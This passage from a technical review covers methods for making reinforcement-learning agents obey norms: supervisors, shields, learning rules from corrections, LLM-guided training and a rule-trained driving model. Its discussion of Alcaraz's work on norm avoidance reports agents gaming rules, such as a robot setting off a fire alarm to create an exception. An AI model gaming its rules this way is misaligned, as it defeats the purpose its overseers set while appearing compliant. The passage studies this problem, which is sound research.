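| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Penalties during training removed about five-sixths of the violations but still left one ghost eaten in every seven games. Blocking alone removed all the violations but ruined the agent's play, much as adding a checker after training worsened the performance of Krasowski and Althoff's ships. Using both gave the best results. Only one ghost died, in a collision just as Pac-Man ate the special pellet.

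Neufeld then added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts. Agents trained with it ate 0.851 blue ghosts per game, the same as agents trained without norms. Wang's ratings have no equivalent, because they turn a permission into either a reward or a penalty.

### Rules learned from corrections

Somebody still has to write Neufeld's norms in advance. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that starts with no moral rules and learns them from criticism. The agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge and can knock people off as it crosses. People also sometimes fall into the water as they wander, and they will drown without help.

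Suppose one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the agent's way to the drowning person. The agent has learned two rules, "if someone is on the bridge, wait" and "if someone is drowning, rescue them", but it has not learned which matters more.

1. A program labels the state with the morally relevant facts, and both rules apply.
2. The system checks whether any next move would satisfy both. None does, because the rescue requires stepping onto the bridge.
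3. With no ranking between the rules, it picks one at random, say waiting.
4. A shield removes the step onto the bridge, and the RL policy chooses among the remaining moves.
5. A "moral judge", who can be a person or a program, objects that the agent should have rescued someone because that person was drowning.
6. The system would now add the rescue rule if it were missing. Since it already has the rule, it only ranks it above waiting, and it will attempt the rescue next time.

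The agent still has to get a case wrong first, but one correction is enough to change the rule.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first working version. It enforces bans with a shield, which can stop the agent from pushing people off the bridge. A duty such as rescuing someone takes skill, so a separate network learns how to fulfil it. In initial tests in simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned the reasons it was taught and acted on the duties that followed from them. A hand-written program acted as the moral judge, so the tests do not show how the system would handle criticism from real people.

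### Coverage, consistency, explanation and conflict

| | LLM ratings | Neufeld's supervisor | Reason-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any event that a program can describe in words | Written norms and whatever follows from them | Reasons that the judge has pointed out |
| Consistency | May vary between runs and between models | Same facts, same verdict | Same, except for random choices between unranked rules |
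| Explanation | Fluent text that may not match the verdict | A proof from written norms | The fact and the rule it triggered |
| Conflicts between norms | The LLM weighs them afresh, or the ratings add up | People set priorities in advance | Corrections set priorities |

The LLM's advantage is that it can handle cases nobody wrote a rule for. GPT-3.5 didn't need a rule about vases, whereas the supervisor would have let the agent break them until somebody wrote one. The explicit systems are better on the other three counts, but they also have trouble with conflicts.

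Neufeld's supervisor treats an action as fully compliant if it obeys the stronger of two conflicting norms. This is fair to a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but too lenient if the agent caused the conflict, for example by making two promises it couldn't keep. The supervisor also poorly handles duties that arise from a violation. An agent that misses an appointment should at least phone, but the supervisor would give it the same penalty whether it phoned or not.

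The reason-based agent learns a fixed ranking, so once it ranks rescue above waiting, rescue takes priority even if it is unlikely to succeed and crossing would knock somebody else into the water. Dargasz describes pushing a person off the bridge to save someone from drowning as arguably sound reasoning. Many people would disagree, but they could at least see which ranking to change. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of trolley-style dilemmas to test how agents handle such cases, and reports key limitations in existing safe-RL methods.

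An LLM could also act as the moral judge, proposing a rule and a reason for a person to approve before the agent adopts the rule. That would combine the LLM's coverage with rules that people can inspect. Baum and colleagues leave the handling of contradictory corrections to future work, so the LLM would have to be consistent. If it ranked rescue above waiting in one correction and below it in another, the agent's ranking would contradict itself.

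### Obeying a norm and acting for its reason

Baum and colleagues object to moral training that relies on reward alone. An agent trained this way does whatever it expects to bring the most reward, so it learns to avoid punishment without considering why it is punished.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) helps make this objection precise. Metanormative theory is the part of philosophy that studies what terms such as "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across ethics, law and other areas. It distinguishes a right action from a fitting response. Suppose two people donate to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Both do the right thing, but only the first responds fittingly. A trained RL agent can offer no justification beyond "it maximized the reward", which Knoks and Slavkovik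 call uninformative. They also point out that reasons come in different kinds, while reward signals are numbers, which one can always add together, a problem illustrated by Wang's ten vases.

One reply is that a rule requires only behaviour, so a driver who stops at a red light just for fear of a fine has still obeyed the law. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that compliance is a clear criterion for calling behaviour moral when the norms are given. They doubt that it captures what morality is, but a city that wants ambulances to get through does not need to settle that question. The reply seems right for a written rule with a reliable test of compliance.

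It works less well for unwritten norms, because tests cover only a few cases and the agent's behaviour elsewhere depends on what it learned to respond to. In Wang's first world, the vase never moved, and the learner's state contained only the agent's position and what it was carrying. The agent therefore learned to avoid a particular square. If someone moved the vase, the learned values would steer the agent around an empty square. Only the precaution step would react to the vase, and it would do so 30% of the time. The agent could have earned its perfect score in the original test without responding to vases at all. Moving the vase or replacing it with a cushion would have been a simple way to check.

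An agent can also obey every rule while defeating the rules' purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, develops a successor to Neufeld's approach and identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms. In one form, the agent itself creates the conditions for an exception. For instance, a robot that may leave a room only when the fire alarm is ringing could learn to set off the alarm, and a count of violations would not detect this.

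One possible response is to reward stated reasons as well as decisions, as *MoralReason* (2025) does when training LLM agents on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. But GPT-4o-mini gave the right reason for not waking the baby and then chose to wake it, so a good explanation does not guarantee a good decision. The reason-based agent links reasons to actions more strongly, because its shield removes actions that conflict with the reason it selected. It will respond to a drowning person wherever they fall in, provided the program labelling the scene detects that they are drowning.

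## Training methods that limit the harm of wrong LLM guidance

When an LLM's score goes straight into the reward, as in the previous two sections, the learner is trained on mistaken scores in the same way as correct ones. Several research groups have tried to use an LLM's advice in training without passing its mistakes on to the finished policy. They mostly wanted faster learning, and none set out to enforce rules, but their methods matter for rules because each one determines how far the learner may depart from the LLM's recommendations.

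### A standing limit on disagreement

Pang, Wang and Li (2024), in *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making*, keep the learner's policy close to the LLM's. (They are a different team from the one that built iLLM-TSC.) Their simulated car starts in the left lane of a four-lane highway with 30 other vehicles and has 20 seconds to reach a point 500 metres ahead in the right lane. At each step of training, GPT-4o receives a description of the traffic and recommends one of five actions, the same five that were available to the car in Anvar and colleagues' work.

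The advice affects training in two ways. The first is a limit on how much the learner's policy $\pi$ may differ from the LLM's policy $\pi^e$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{e})\bigr]\le 0.1$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 when the two policies give every action the same probability, and 1 when they never choose the same action. A multiplier enforces the limit on disagreement, just as it would enforce a limit on cost in a constrained Markov decision process. If the LLM recommends one action with certainty, a policy that picks that action about 81% of the time just meets the limit.

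The second method replaces dangerous actions. A program calculates the time to collision with the vehicles ahead and behind, and if it is too short, the car takes GPT-4o's action instead of its own. This happens only in randomly selected training episodes and never after training.

In 50 test runs without the LLM, the trained car reached its target 90% of the time and crashed in the other 10%. A car trained by RL alone succeeded in 8%. The trained policy takes 0.01 seconds per decision, while GPT-4o takes 3.72 seconds.

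The car performed worse in tests when it had more help during training. When GPT-4o could step in during every training episode, the car earned higher returns in training but succeeded in only 44% of test runs and crashed in 56%. Pang and colleagues attribute the poor test results to a lack of exploration.

The design gives little protection against wrong advice from GPT-4o. The limit on how far the policy can disagree with GPT-4o never relaxes, and the program that detects dangerous actions doesn't check the actions GPT-4o substitutes for them. The experiments don't test deliberately wrong advice or count traffic violations, and the paper does not report how often GPT-4o succeeds when it drives by itself.

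### Limits that expire

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *CAMEL*, also restrict the learner to actions near the LLM's, but only early in training. Their learners control simulated robots that hop or walk. Before training, Google's Gemini 2.0 writes five short Python programs for each robot, and people choose one after watching videos of the results. At first, each component of the learner's action must be within 0.3 of the chosen program's value. If the program would apply a torque of 0.5 to a joint, the learner can choose anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

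At step $t$ of a training run of $T$ steps, the restriction applies with probability

$$\epsilon_t=\max\Bigl(1-\frac{t}{0.2\,T},\;0\Bigr)$$

The bounds always apply at the start of training, half the time after 10% of training, and never after 20%. The policy receives the current bounds as an input, so it can learn to act with and without them.

Gemini's programs were poor controllers. The chosen hopping program had a return of 408, against about 3,245 for an expert policy trained by RL. Another candidate scored 1,007, but a hopper can score about 1,000 by standing still, so people had to judge the videos as well as the scores. The chosen program still helped the hopper learn faster. For a four-legged robot, guidance from Gemini's program worked nearly as well as guidance from an expert policy. For a two-legged walker, Gemini's program mostly made the robot stand or tilt, and the learner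 finished near the level it reached without guidance.

Zhao and colleagues also tested useless advice by centring the restriction on random actions. The learner's final returns were still close to those without guidance. When they removed both the fading of the restriction and the extra input, random guidance prevented the learner from finding an effective policy. This is decent evidence that fading out the restriction protects against a bad program, provided the learner can tell when the restriction applies.

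In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM reviews a replay of the learner's latest run to decide whether it needs help. If it does, a second LLM writes a program that adds a correction to the learner's actions. In one task, the learner must drive an underpowered car up a hill by rocking back and forth. The unguided learner ended up staying still, which saves energy, while the guided one succeeded immediately after a 3,000-step intervention. In separate tests, interventions that lasted too long hindered learning.

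Ma and colleagues prove that the learner still converges to the best policy if guided behaviour is at least as good as the learner's own in every state. They call this condition reasonable because the system can always choose not to intervene. But an LLM makes that choice, so the proof does not cover an LLM that wrongly thinks it is helping.

### Hints that the learner can ignore

Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, leave the learner's actions and reward alone and put the advice into what it observes. Every five steps, Llama 3 70B reads a text map of a small grid world and recommends the next action. The learner's observation $o$ becomes

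$$o'=(o,\;h,\;h_{\text{avail}})$$

where $h$ is the recommended action and $h_{\text{avail}}$ is 1 when there is a new hint and 0 otherwise. PPO then trains the policy as usual. If following the hints tends to earn reward, the policy learns to follow them.

| Task | No hints | LLM hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
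| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The figures are final success rates, and the perfect hints came from a planning program. On the hardest task, the LLM's hints produced about half the improvement that perfect hints did. On the door task, the LLM's hints produced almost none of the improvement that perfect hints did. On the easiest task, where every version ended at 100%, the learner with LLM hints reached 50% success nine times faster.

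Jain and Grossmann checked 30 hints by hand and found that 73% recommended the best action. They argue that the learner ignores bad hints, which is plausible, but they didn't test it with deliberately wrong ones. Even so, if the hints are usually right but wrong in one kind of situation that the policy can't distinguish from its observations, it will follow the wrong hints along with the right ones.

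### Guidance that fades

*MIRA* changes how the learner interprets its own experience. An LLM supplies subgoals and short sequences of actions, which go into a memory, and the learner adds successful sequences of its own. A program compares each of the learner's steps with the memory and computes a utility $U_t$. This is the product of four numbers: the confidence in the stored sequence, the progress it should bring, how well its subgoal fits the present one, and how closely the learner's step resembles it. In place of the advantage $A_t$, PPO then uses

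$$\tilde A_t=\eta_t A_t+\xi_t U_t$$

Over training, $\eta_t$ rises to 1 and $\xi_t$ falls to 0.

Suppose the learner takes an action that the LLM recommended ($U_t=0.4$) but that turns out slightly worse than expected ($A_t=-0.1$). With early weights of, say, $\eta_t=0.5$ and $\xi_t=0.4$, the weighted sum is $-0.05+0.16=0.11$, so PPO makes the action more likely. With late weights of 1 and 0.02, the sum is $-0.1+0.008=-0.092$, so PPO makes the action less likely because the learner's experience now outweighs the LLM's advice.

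In a task where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, MIRA succeeded in 95.3% of runs on new layouts, while PPO alone succeeded in 2.3%. LLM4Teach, which trains the learner to imitate an LLM, reached 97.0%. In a version of the task with distracting objects, MIRA needed about 30 calls to the LLM, while LLM4Teach needed more than 500.

The system normally screens new advice during training, for example by asking the LLM several times and discarding answers it doesn't repeat. To test the effect of unreliable advice, the researchers turned the screening off late in training and replaced OpenAI's o4-mini with Gemini Pro, which had given a misguided answer in the same task. Learning slowed and the final return dropped slightly. This was a mild test, because the advice had little weight left by then.

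Using a different LLM from the start made more difference. Gemma 3's guidance, for example, included checking the door after every pickup, and the learner wasted steps and performed poorly. The paper proves that MIRA's updates approach those of ordinary PPO as $\xi_t$ vanishes, but this doesn't guarantee that the two end up with the same policy. PPO can get stuck at a suboptimal policy, and which one may depend on the learner's policy when the guidance ends.

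### Advice broken on purpose

The most careful test of bad advice is in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026). The agent has to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program that does this with eight skills. Kadkol and Wong then replaced one or two of the skills with random actions and measured how well a learner performed when guided by the damaged program.

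One study compared two ways to use the program. The first pretrains the learner on the actions in the program's successful runs, so it starts out copying them. The second teaches the learner only which states tend to lead to success, and every action in a given state starts with the same value. In both, the learner also follows the program in 25% of its steps at first, falling to 2.5%.

The second method worked well even with damaged guidance. Without any guidance, the learner's return stayed near zero. When random actions replaced the skill for picking up the key, the return reached about 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps. This damaged program scored 0.88 on its own, because an agent acting at random beside a key soon picks it up. With the skill for reaching the box damaged instead, the program scored only about 0.2, but the learner's return still got close to 0.9 by the end of two million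 steps. When two skills were damaged, the learner's return was around 0.6 for the worst pair.

Copying the program worked poorly when one skill was damaged. The learner started with the program's good behavior, but its performance fell to near zero between 500,000 and a million steps and recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by the end. Errors in advice about which situations are promising seem to do less harm than errors in advice about what to do in them.

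Random actions are an easy error to overcome, though, because they don't consistently mislead the learner. Kadkol and Wong also tested the copying method with handwritten bad advice that ignored whether the agent was carrying the key, so it might send the agent to the door first. With this advice, the learner's return on the same task levelled off near 0.1. Kadkol and Wong didn't test this more realistic error with the method that learns which states are promising.

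### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

These protections rest on experiments or on assumptions about the advice. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a form of reward shaping with a guarantee that holds however bad the LLM's scores are. The guarantee comes from a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell.

The LLM gives each state $s$ a score from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to finishing its current subgoal. Multiplying the score by a constant gives the potential $\Phi(s)$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the learner receives the ordinary reward plus

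$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The scores affect the reward only through their change from one state to the next, so the agent gains by moving to a higher-scoring state and loses by moving to a lower-scoring one.

To see why this leaves the best policy alone, add up the extra terms over a run of $T$ steps, discounting each as usual:

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr]+\bigl[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\bigr]+\cdots+\bigl[\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\bigr]$$

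The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second, and so on down the line. Sums that collapse like this are called telescoping. Only the two ends remain:

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first of these shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. So the new expected return $J'$ of any policy $\pi$ is

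$$J'(\pi)=J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi(s_0)\bigr]$$

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy loses the same amount and their order, including which one is best, stays the same.

Using the LLM's scores as a potential protects even against consistent bias, which averaging repeated scores can't remove. With a bias towards slow driving, like the one in Anvar and colleagues' experiment, the car would get a bonus for slowing down but lose it later.

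Hounwanou and colleagues checked the result on a tiny example with three states in a row. Moving forward twice ends the task and earns 1. Staying costs 0.1 and returns the agent to the first state. With $\gamma=0.9$, moving forward is best and has a value of 0.9. They tried four potentials:

| Potential | Value of the best policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.90 | Move forward |
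| 1 everywhere | 0.71 | Move forward |
| Signs flipped | 1.40 | Move forward |
| Values 10 to 20 times the reward | −5.05 | Move forward |

According to the formula for $J'$, a potential of 1 everywhere should lower the value by exactly 1, to −0.1, but the value printed in the second row is $0.9-1+0.81$. The extra 0.81 is $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, the term for the final state, which doesn't vanish because the task ends after two steps.

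That leftover can change the best policy. Suppose the potential is −10 in the final state and 0 elsewhere. Moving forward is then worth $0.9-8.1=-7.2$, while staying forever is worth $-0.1/(1-0.9)=-1$, so the best policy is never to finish. The LLM's scores can't be negative, but they could still bias the agent toward one ending over another, for instance if a crash scores higher than an arrival. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this.

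Changes of subgoal cause a similar problem. The LLM's score depends on the subgoal $g$ as well as the state, and the published formula uses the same $g$ in both terms:

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s',g)-\Phi(s,g)$$

When the agent finishes subgoal $g$ and starts another, $g'$, the next step subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$, which doesn't cancel the $\gamma\Phi(s',g)$ the agent just received. A finished subgoal has a score near 1 and a new one may be near 0, so the agent keeps most of the difference as a bonus. If the LLM's plan includes unnecessary subgoals, the agent earns this bonus for completing them too. Using the new subgoal in the first term, $\gamma\Phi(s',g')$, would restore the cancellation.

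Even with both repairs, the theorem covers only which policy is best, not whether or how quickly the learner finds it. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. *MIRA* compares its method with an earlier one by Bhambri and colleagues, which builds potential-based shaping from an LLM's plans. The earlier method learned faster than MIRA at first but levelled off at a lower return.

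### Plans from a small model

Hounwanou and colleagues tested their LLM planner separately, on 20 grid tasks that had human-written lists of subgoals. Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model, produced a readable plan every time, but its plans covered only 54.8% of the human subgoals on average. They were also too long, with 8 steps compared to about 3.6 in the human lists.

An agent trained to fetch a key and open a door, with the LLM's current subgoal as an extra input, succeeded in 9.3% of late training episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO. With three runs each and very short training, the gap could easily be due to chance. The agent did not get past its first subgoal in any run. The program that decided when a subgoal was complete looked for phrases such as "pick up" and "unlock the door", but the LLM wrote instructions such as moving down to reach a wall.

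This experiment didn't use the shaping, because scoring states would have taken about two LLM calls per step, or weeks of computing on the researchers' machines. The paper therefore includes a theorem and a three-state check, but no test that uses an LLM's actual scores as a potential.

### Two routes and a penalty of 5

The guarantee has a serious drawback for enforcing rules. Suppose an agent can reach the same goal by two routes, with no discounting ($\gamma=1$). The forbidden route earns a reward of 10, with no penalty for breaking the rule, and the permitted route earns 8.

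An LLM that knows the rule could subtract 5 from the forbidden route. That route then earns 5, and the permitted one becomes best.

Alternatively, the LLM could use the same 5 as a potential, with $\Phi=-5$ on the forbidden route and $\Phi=0$ at the start, at the goal and on the permitted route. Entering the forbidden route then adds $-5-0=-5$ to the agent's reward, and leaving it for the goal adds $0-(-5)=+5$. The route's total reward is still 10, so it remains the best choice.

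| What the LLM does | Forbidden route | Permitted route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 | Forbidden |
| Penalises the forbidden route by 5 | 5 | 8 | Permitted |
| Gives the forbidden route a potential of −5 | 10 | 8 | Forbidden |
| Penalises the permitted route by 5, by mistake | 10 | 3 | Forbidden |
| Gives the permitted route a potential of −5, by mistake | 10 | 8 | Forbidden |

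The mistaken penalty widens the forbidden route's lead from 2 points to 7, so a later correction has to be 5 points larger. If the 10-point route had been legal, penalising it by mistake would make the agent give up 2 points for no benefit. The potential does no harm in either case.

But the potential also can't change the best policy when the LLM is right. If the best policy is the same for every $\Phi$, then a perfect adviser's $\Phi$ gives the same best policy as $\Phi=0$, which is no advice at all. A method that guarantees that wrong advice can't change the best policy therefore also prevents right advice from enforcing a rule that the reward leaves out.

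In practice, a potential might keep the agent off the forbidden route for a while, because the loss comes before the gain and a poorly trained agent may not have learned about the gain yet. More training will tend to remove this compliance.

Hounwanou and colleagues recommend that anyone who shapes rewards with an LLM either use a potential function or explain why not. A designer has a good reason not to use one when the reward omits a rule, because the designer wants the best policy to change.

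### What hints and fading guidance can enforce

No such theorem exists for hints, but they have the same problem. If the LLM's hint is to take the permitted route, the agent can try both routes, find that following the hint lowers its reward by 2 points, and learn to disregard it. Jain and Grossmann's learner can ignore bad advice, but it treats any advice that lowers its reward as bad.

Hints can also help with a different failure, where the reward includes the rule but the agent can't tell when the rule applies. Suppose the 10-point route is closed on 20% of days, and the simulator subtracts 5 points for using it then. If the agent can't tell which days the route is closed, always taking it earns $10-0.2\times5=9$ points on average. The other route earns only 8, so the agent always takes the 10-point route and breaks the rule on every closed day. With accurate hints, it can take the other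 route on closed days, earning an average of $0.8\times10+0.2\times8=9.6$ points without ever breaking the rule.

The hints don't have to be very accurate. If the route is closed on a share $q$ of the days when the LLM reports it closed, using it on those days earns $10-5q$ on average. The agent does better to obey the hint when this is less than 8, which happens when $q$ is above 0.4. Training on this reward enforces the rule and also makes the agent tolerant of the LLM's errors, because the agent learns from the reward how much to trust the LLM. The method would suit a controller whose own sensors can't identify an emergency vehicle, as long as the training reward includes a penalty for blocking one.

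The outcome is less clear when guidance fades. Once CAMEL's restriction expires or MIRA's $\xi_t$ approaches zero, only the reward drives learning. An agent that still explores will find the 10-point route and switch to it. An agent that has stopped exploring may stay on the permitted route, but it could just as easily keep following wrong advice. The agent can recover from wrong guidance only to the extent that it can also unlearn the rule.

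Pang and colleagues' limit on disagreement doesn't fade, so it can enforce a rule that the reward omits, but only loosely. If the choice of route is the only decision and the LLM always recommends the permitted one, the best policy within the limit still takes the forbidden route about 19% of the time. If the route is one decision in ten and the car agrees with the LLM on the other nine, the average disagreement is 0.1 even when the car takes the forbidden route every time. Limits on average violations have the same weakness with rules that rarely apply. A stricter limit would enforce the rule better but would also hold the car more tightly to the LLM's mistakes.

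An LLM that overrides actions during operation can enforce a rule regardless of what the policy has learned, but its errors then directly affect the controller's behaviour. Adjusting how strongly the learner follows the LLM therefore cannot make it both obey correct advice that conflicts with its reward and resist wrong advice, so the system needs a separate way to determine which advice is correct.

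A sensible design would have a person check the few statements that must hold regardless of reward, and put these into a cost function or a shield. The LLM's unchecked advice about how to do the task would go into a potential, where it may speed up learning. The two are compatible because the telescoping argument works for any reward, including one that already contains a penalty. If the simulator subtracts 5 for the forbidden route, that route totals 5 and the permitted route totals 8. No potential the LLM supplies can then make the forbidden route best again, provided the potential is zero at the goal.

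## One driving model that reasons about traffic rules and controls the car

In the systems described so far, a language model interpreted the rule and a separate controller acted. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does both. It is a vision-language model with an added output for control signals, so the network that interprets the road scene also sets the throttle and steering. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained such a model on parts of the UK Highway Code.

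### Copying first, rules second

The model starts as Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open VLM. It receives a front-camera image and text giving the car's speed, other readings and a navigation instruction. It outputs a throttle value between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1, and it can also write an explanation.

The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples with known answers. Dagda and colleagues recorded about 20,000 images in the CARLA driving simulator while a conventional program drove the car along routes and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. The model learns to reproduce the program's controls, along with automatically generated text that describes the scene and what the car should do.

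The second stage is RL, and it handles each recorded scene as follows:

1. A second VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which does no learning itself, turns the image into yes-or-no facts, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is crossing.
2. The driving model proposes an action, and the training program samples four candidates at random around it.
3. A simple model of vehicle motion predicts the result of each candidate a short time ahead.
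4. A logic program works out which rules apply and whether each candidate obeys them.
5. Candidates that score better than the average of the four become more likely.

The reward for a candidate action $a$ is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}-\lVert a-a^{*}\rVert^2$$

The sum covers only the $n$ rules that apply, and $n_{\text{pass}}$ is the number of those the action obeys. The value $s_r$ is +1 if the action obeys rule $r$ and −1 if it breaks it, and $a^{*}$ is the action the automated driver took.

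Suppose a pedestrian is waiting to cross, the speed rule and the give-way rule both apply, and the automated driver kept the throttle at 0.5. A candidate that also keeps the throttle at 0.5, at a legal speed, obeys the speed rule but breaks the give-way rule. The two scores cancel, which leaves a reward of 0.025. A candidate that slows the car by cutting the throttle to 0 obeys both rules and gets $1+0.05-0.25=0.80$. The reward can therefore favor obeying the rules over repeating the action that the model learned to copy.

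Dagda and colleagues compared three RL methods that differ in how they turn the four rewards into a training signal. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. GDPO does this separately for the rule score and the copying penalty. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the average. The division matters when the candidates are nearly alike. If two candidates obey the rules and two break them, with rewards of 1, 1, −1 and −1, both GRPO and Dr. GRPO give signals of +1 and −1. If all four obey and their rewards differ by only 0.01, GRPO still gives signals of about +1 and −1, while Dr. GRPO gives ±0.005. So GRPO can weight tiny differences in copying as heavily as obeying a rule.

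The written explanations matter less than the system's description suggests. The model computes its action from a marker at the end of its input, before it writes any explanation, so the explanation can't influence the action. The reward doesn't depend on the explanation either.

### Compliance with each rule

The logic program has three checks. For speed (Rule 125), it takes the lowest of four limits, based on the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. For following distance (Rule 126), it multiplies an ordinary stopping distance by the largest of several factors:

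$$SD=BSD\times\max\bigl(F_{\text{traffic}},F_{\text{visibility}},F_{\text{road}},F_{\text{vehicle}}\bigr)$$

If the ordinary distance $BSD$ is 50 metres, with a factor of 2 for a wet road and 1.5 for poor visibility, the car must leave 100 metres. Multiplying by both factors would give 150. The researchers had to choose how to combine the factors, just as Krasowski and Althoff had to choose angles for ships.

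The third check, Rule H, covers giving way to people at crossings and junctions. The car passes if it begins to slow down when it should. None of the three checks covers running a red light when nobody is crossing.

These are the average scores over the test scenes in which each rule applied, where −1 means that the model always broke the rule and +1 that it always obeyed:

| Rule | After copying only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
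|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A model with an average score of $s$ obeyed the rule in a fraction $(1+s)/2$ of the scenes. Compliance with the following-distance rule rose only from about 87% to 90%, while compliance with the give-way rule rose from zero to 94% with two of the methods and 100% with the third.

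The model that had only copied the automated driver had an overall pass rate of 92.9% but failed every give-way scene. Dr. GRPO raised the overall rate to 97.6%, a modest gain that doesn't reflect the size of the improvement in give-way scenes, the largest change in the experiment.

RL may have corrected following distance in only three or four scenes. The paper's scores, reported to four decimal places, are exactly what 158 scenes would give with 20 violations after copying, 17 with GRPO and 16 with the other two methods.

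One of the successes for safe speed is also doubtful. On icy roads, compliance rose from 43.6% to 100%, but Dagda and colleagues say they collected their data in clear and rainy weather. The "icy" labels may be mistakes by the VLM that supplies the facts, in which case the driving model learned to slow down for ice that wasn't there. The test can't detect this error because the same VLM and logic program both train and grade the model.

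### Scored on recordings

Both the RL stage and the test used recorded scenes, so the model never drove. In the test, it predicted controls for the next five time steps in each of about 3,600 images, and the logic program checked the predicted motion. The next image in a recording shows where the automated driver went, whatever the model predicted, so the model's errors can't carry over from one image to the next. In live driving they can build up, because a car that steers slightly wrong has to decide again from a new position.

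Testing on a recording also can't show whether the car obeys the rules by hardly moving. The reward includes nothing for reaching the destination, and slowing down tends to help on all three checks. When driving straight, the model trained with Dr. GRPO braked in 38.7% of its decisions and accelerated in 4%, while the models trained with the other two methods braked in about 30% and accelerated in about 10%. That may be the right amount of caution, but only a live test would show whether the car still completed its trips.

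A small trial gives some idea of how recorded and live results compare. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers installed a driving model in a full-size car and had a pedestrian emerge in front of it. The original model passed safely in 1 of 5 runs. A version with further open-loop training, where the model's actions don't affect what it sees next, passed safely in 4 of 5. A version with closed-loop training, where they do, passed safely in 2 of 5. The open-loop version also did best in tests on recorded observations, with a collision-free rate of 98.9%. In those tests, the closed-loop version did worse than the original (64.5% against 78.1%), although it passed safely in one more live run. Five runs each are too few to tell which of those two is better.

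None of the three versions brought the car to a full stop. After the pedestrian appeared, the best one slowed by a further 1.71 metres per second. Dagda and colleagues' give-way check could count that as compliance, since it tests only whether the car has begun to slow as required, not whether it stops for the pedestrian.

### Can a reward teach a rule?

The first section explained why a reward can leave a rule unlearned. Dagda and colleagues' results limit that argument. They wrote the rule into the reward as a check that returns obeyed or broken, and a model that had failed every give-way scene soon passed most or all of them, at least on recordings. A policy can learn a rule from a reward, but it fails to when the reward omits the rule or states it badly, as with the braking zone that a simulated car learned to escape.

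The conditions were favourable, though. The program judged every candidate action immediately, so the model never had to connect a violation with a much earlier decision. The data included scenes recorded specially at pedestrian crossings, which reduced the problem of rare events. The camera image also shows the pedestrian, so the model could learn when the rule applies. Krasowski and Althoff's ship task was harder because each encounter required a long series of decisions, and putting the sea rules in the reward reduced violations only slightly.

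Compliance with the following-distance rule improved very little, although the rule was stated just as precisely. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to long interactions with other vehicles, which the model has difficulty learning. Their short predictions may contribute. If the car is already far too close to the one in front, no throttle setting can restore the gap in so short a time. All four candidates then break the rule and get the same −1, which cancels out when the method subtracts the average, so the model gets no signal about the rule in these scenes. Giving way is easier to learn because a car can begin to slow down immediately.

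There is also some doubt about what taught the model to give way. Dagda and colleagues retrained it with Dr. GRPO, leaving one rule out of the reward each time, and measured violations of all three rules:

| Left out of the reward | Giving way | Safe speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Giving way | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
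| Following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

The paper concludes that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. The figures for following distance are consistent with this, but leaving out the speed rule produced almost as many give-way violations as leaving out the give-way rule.

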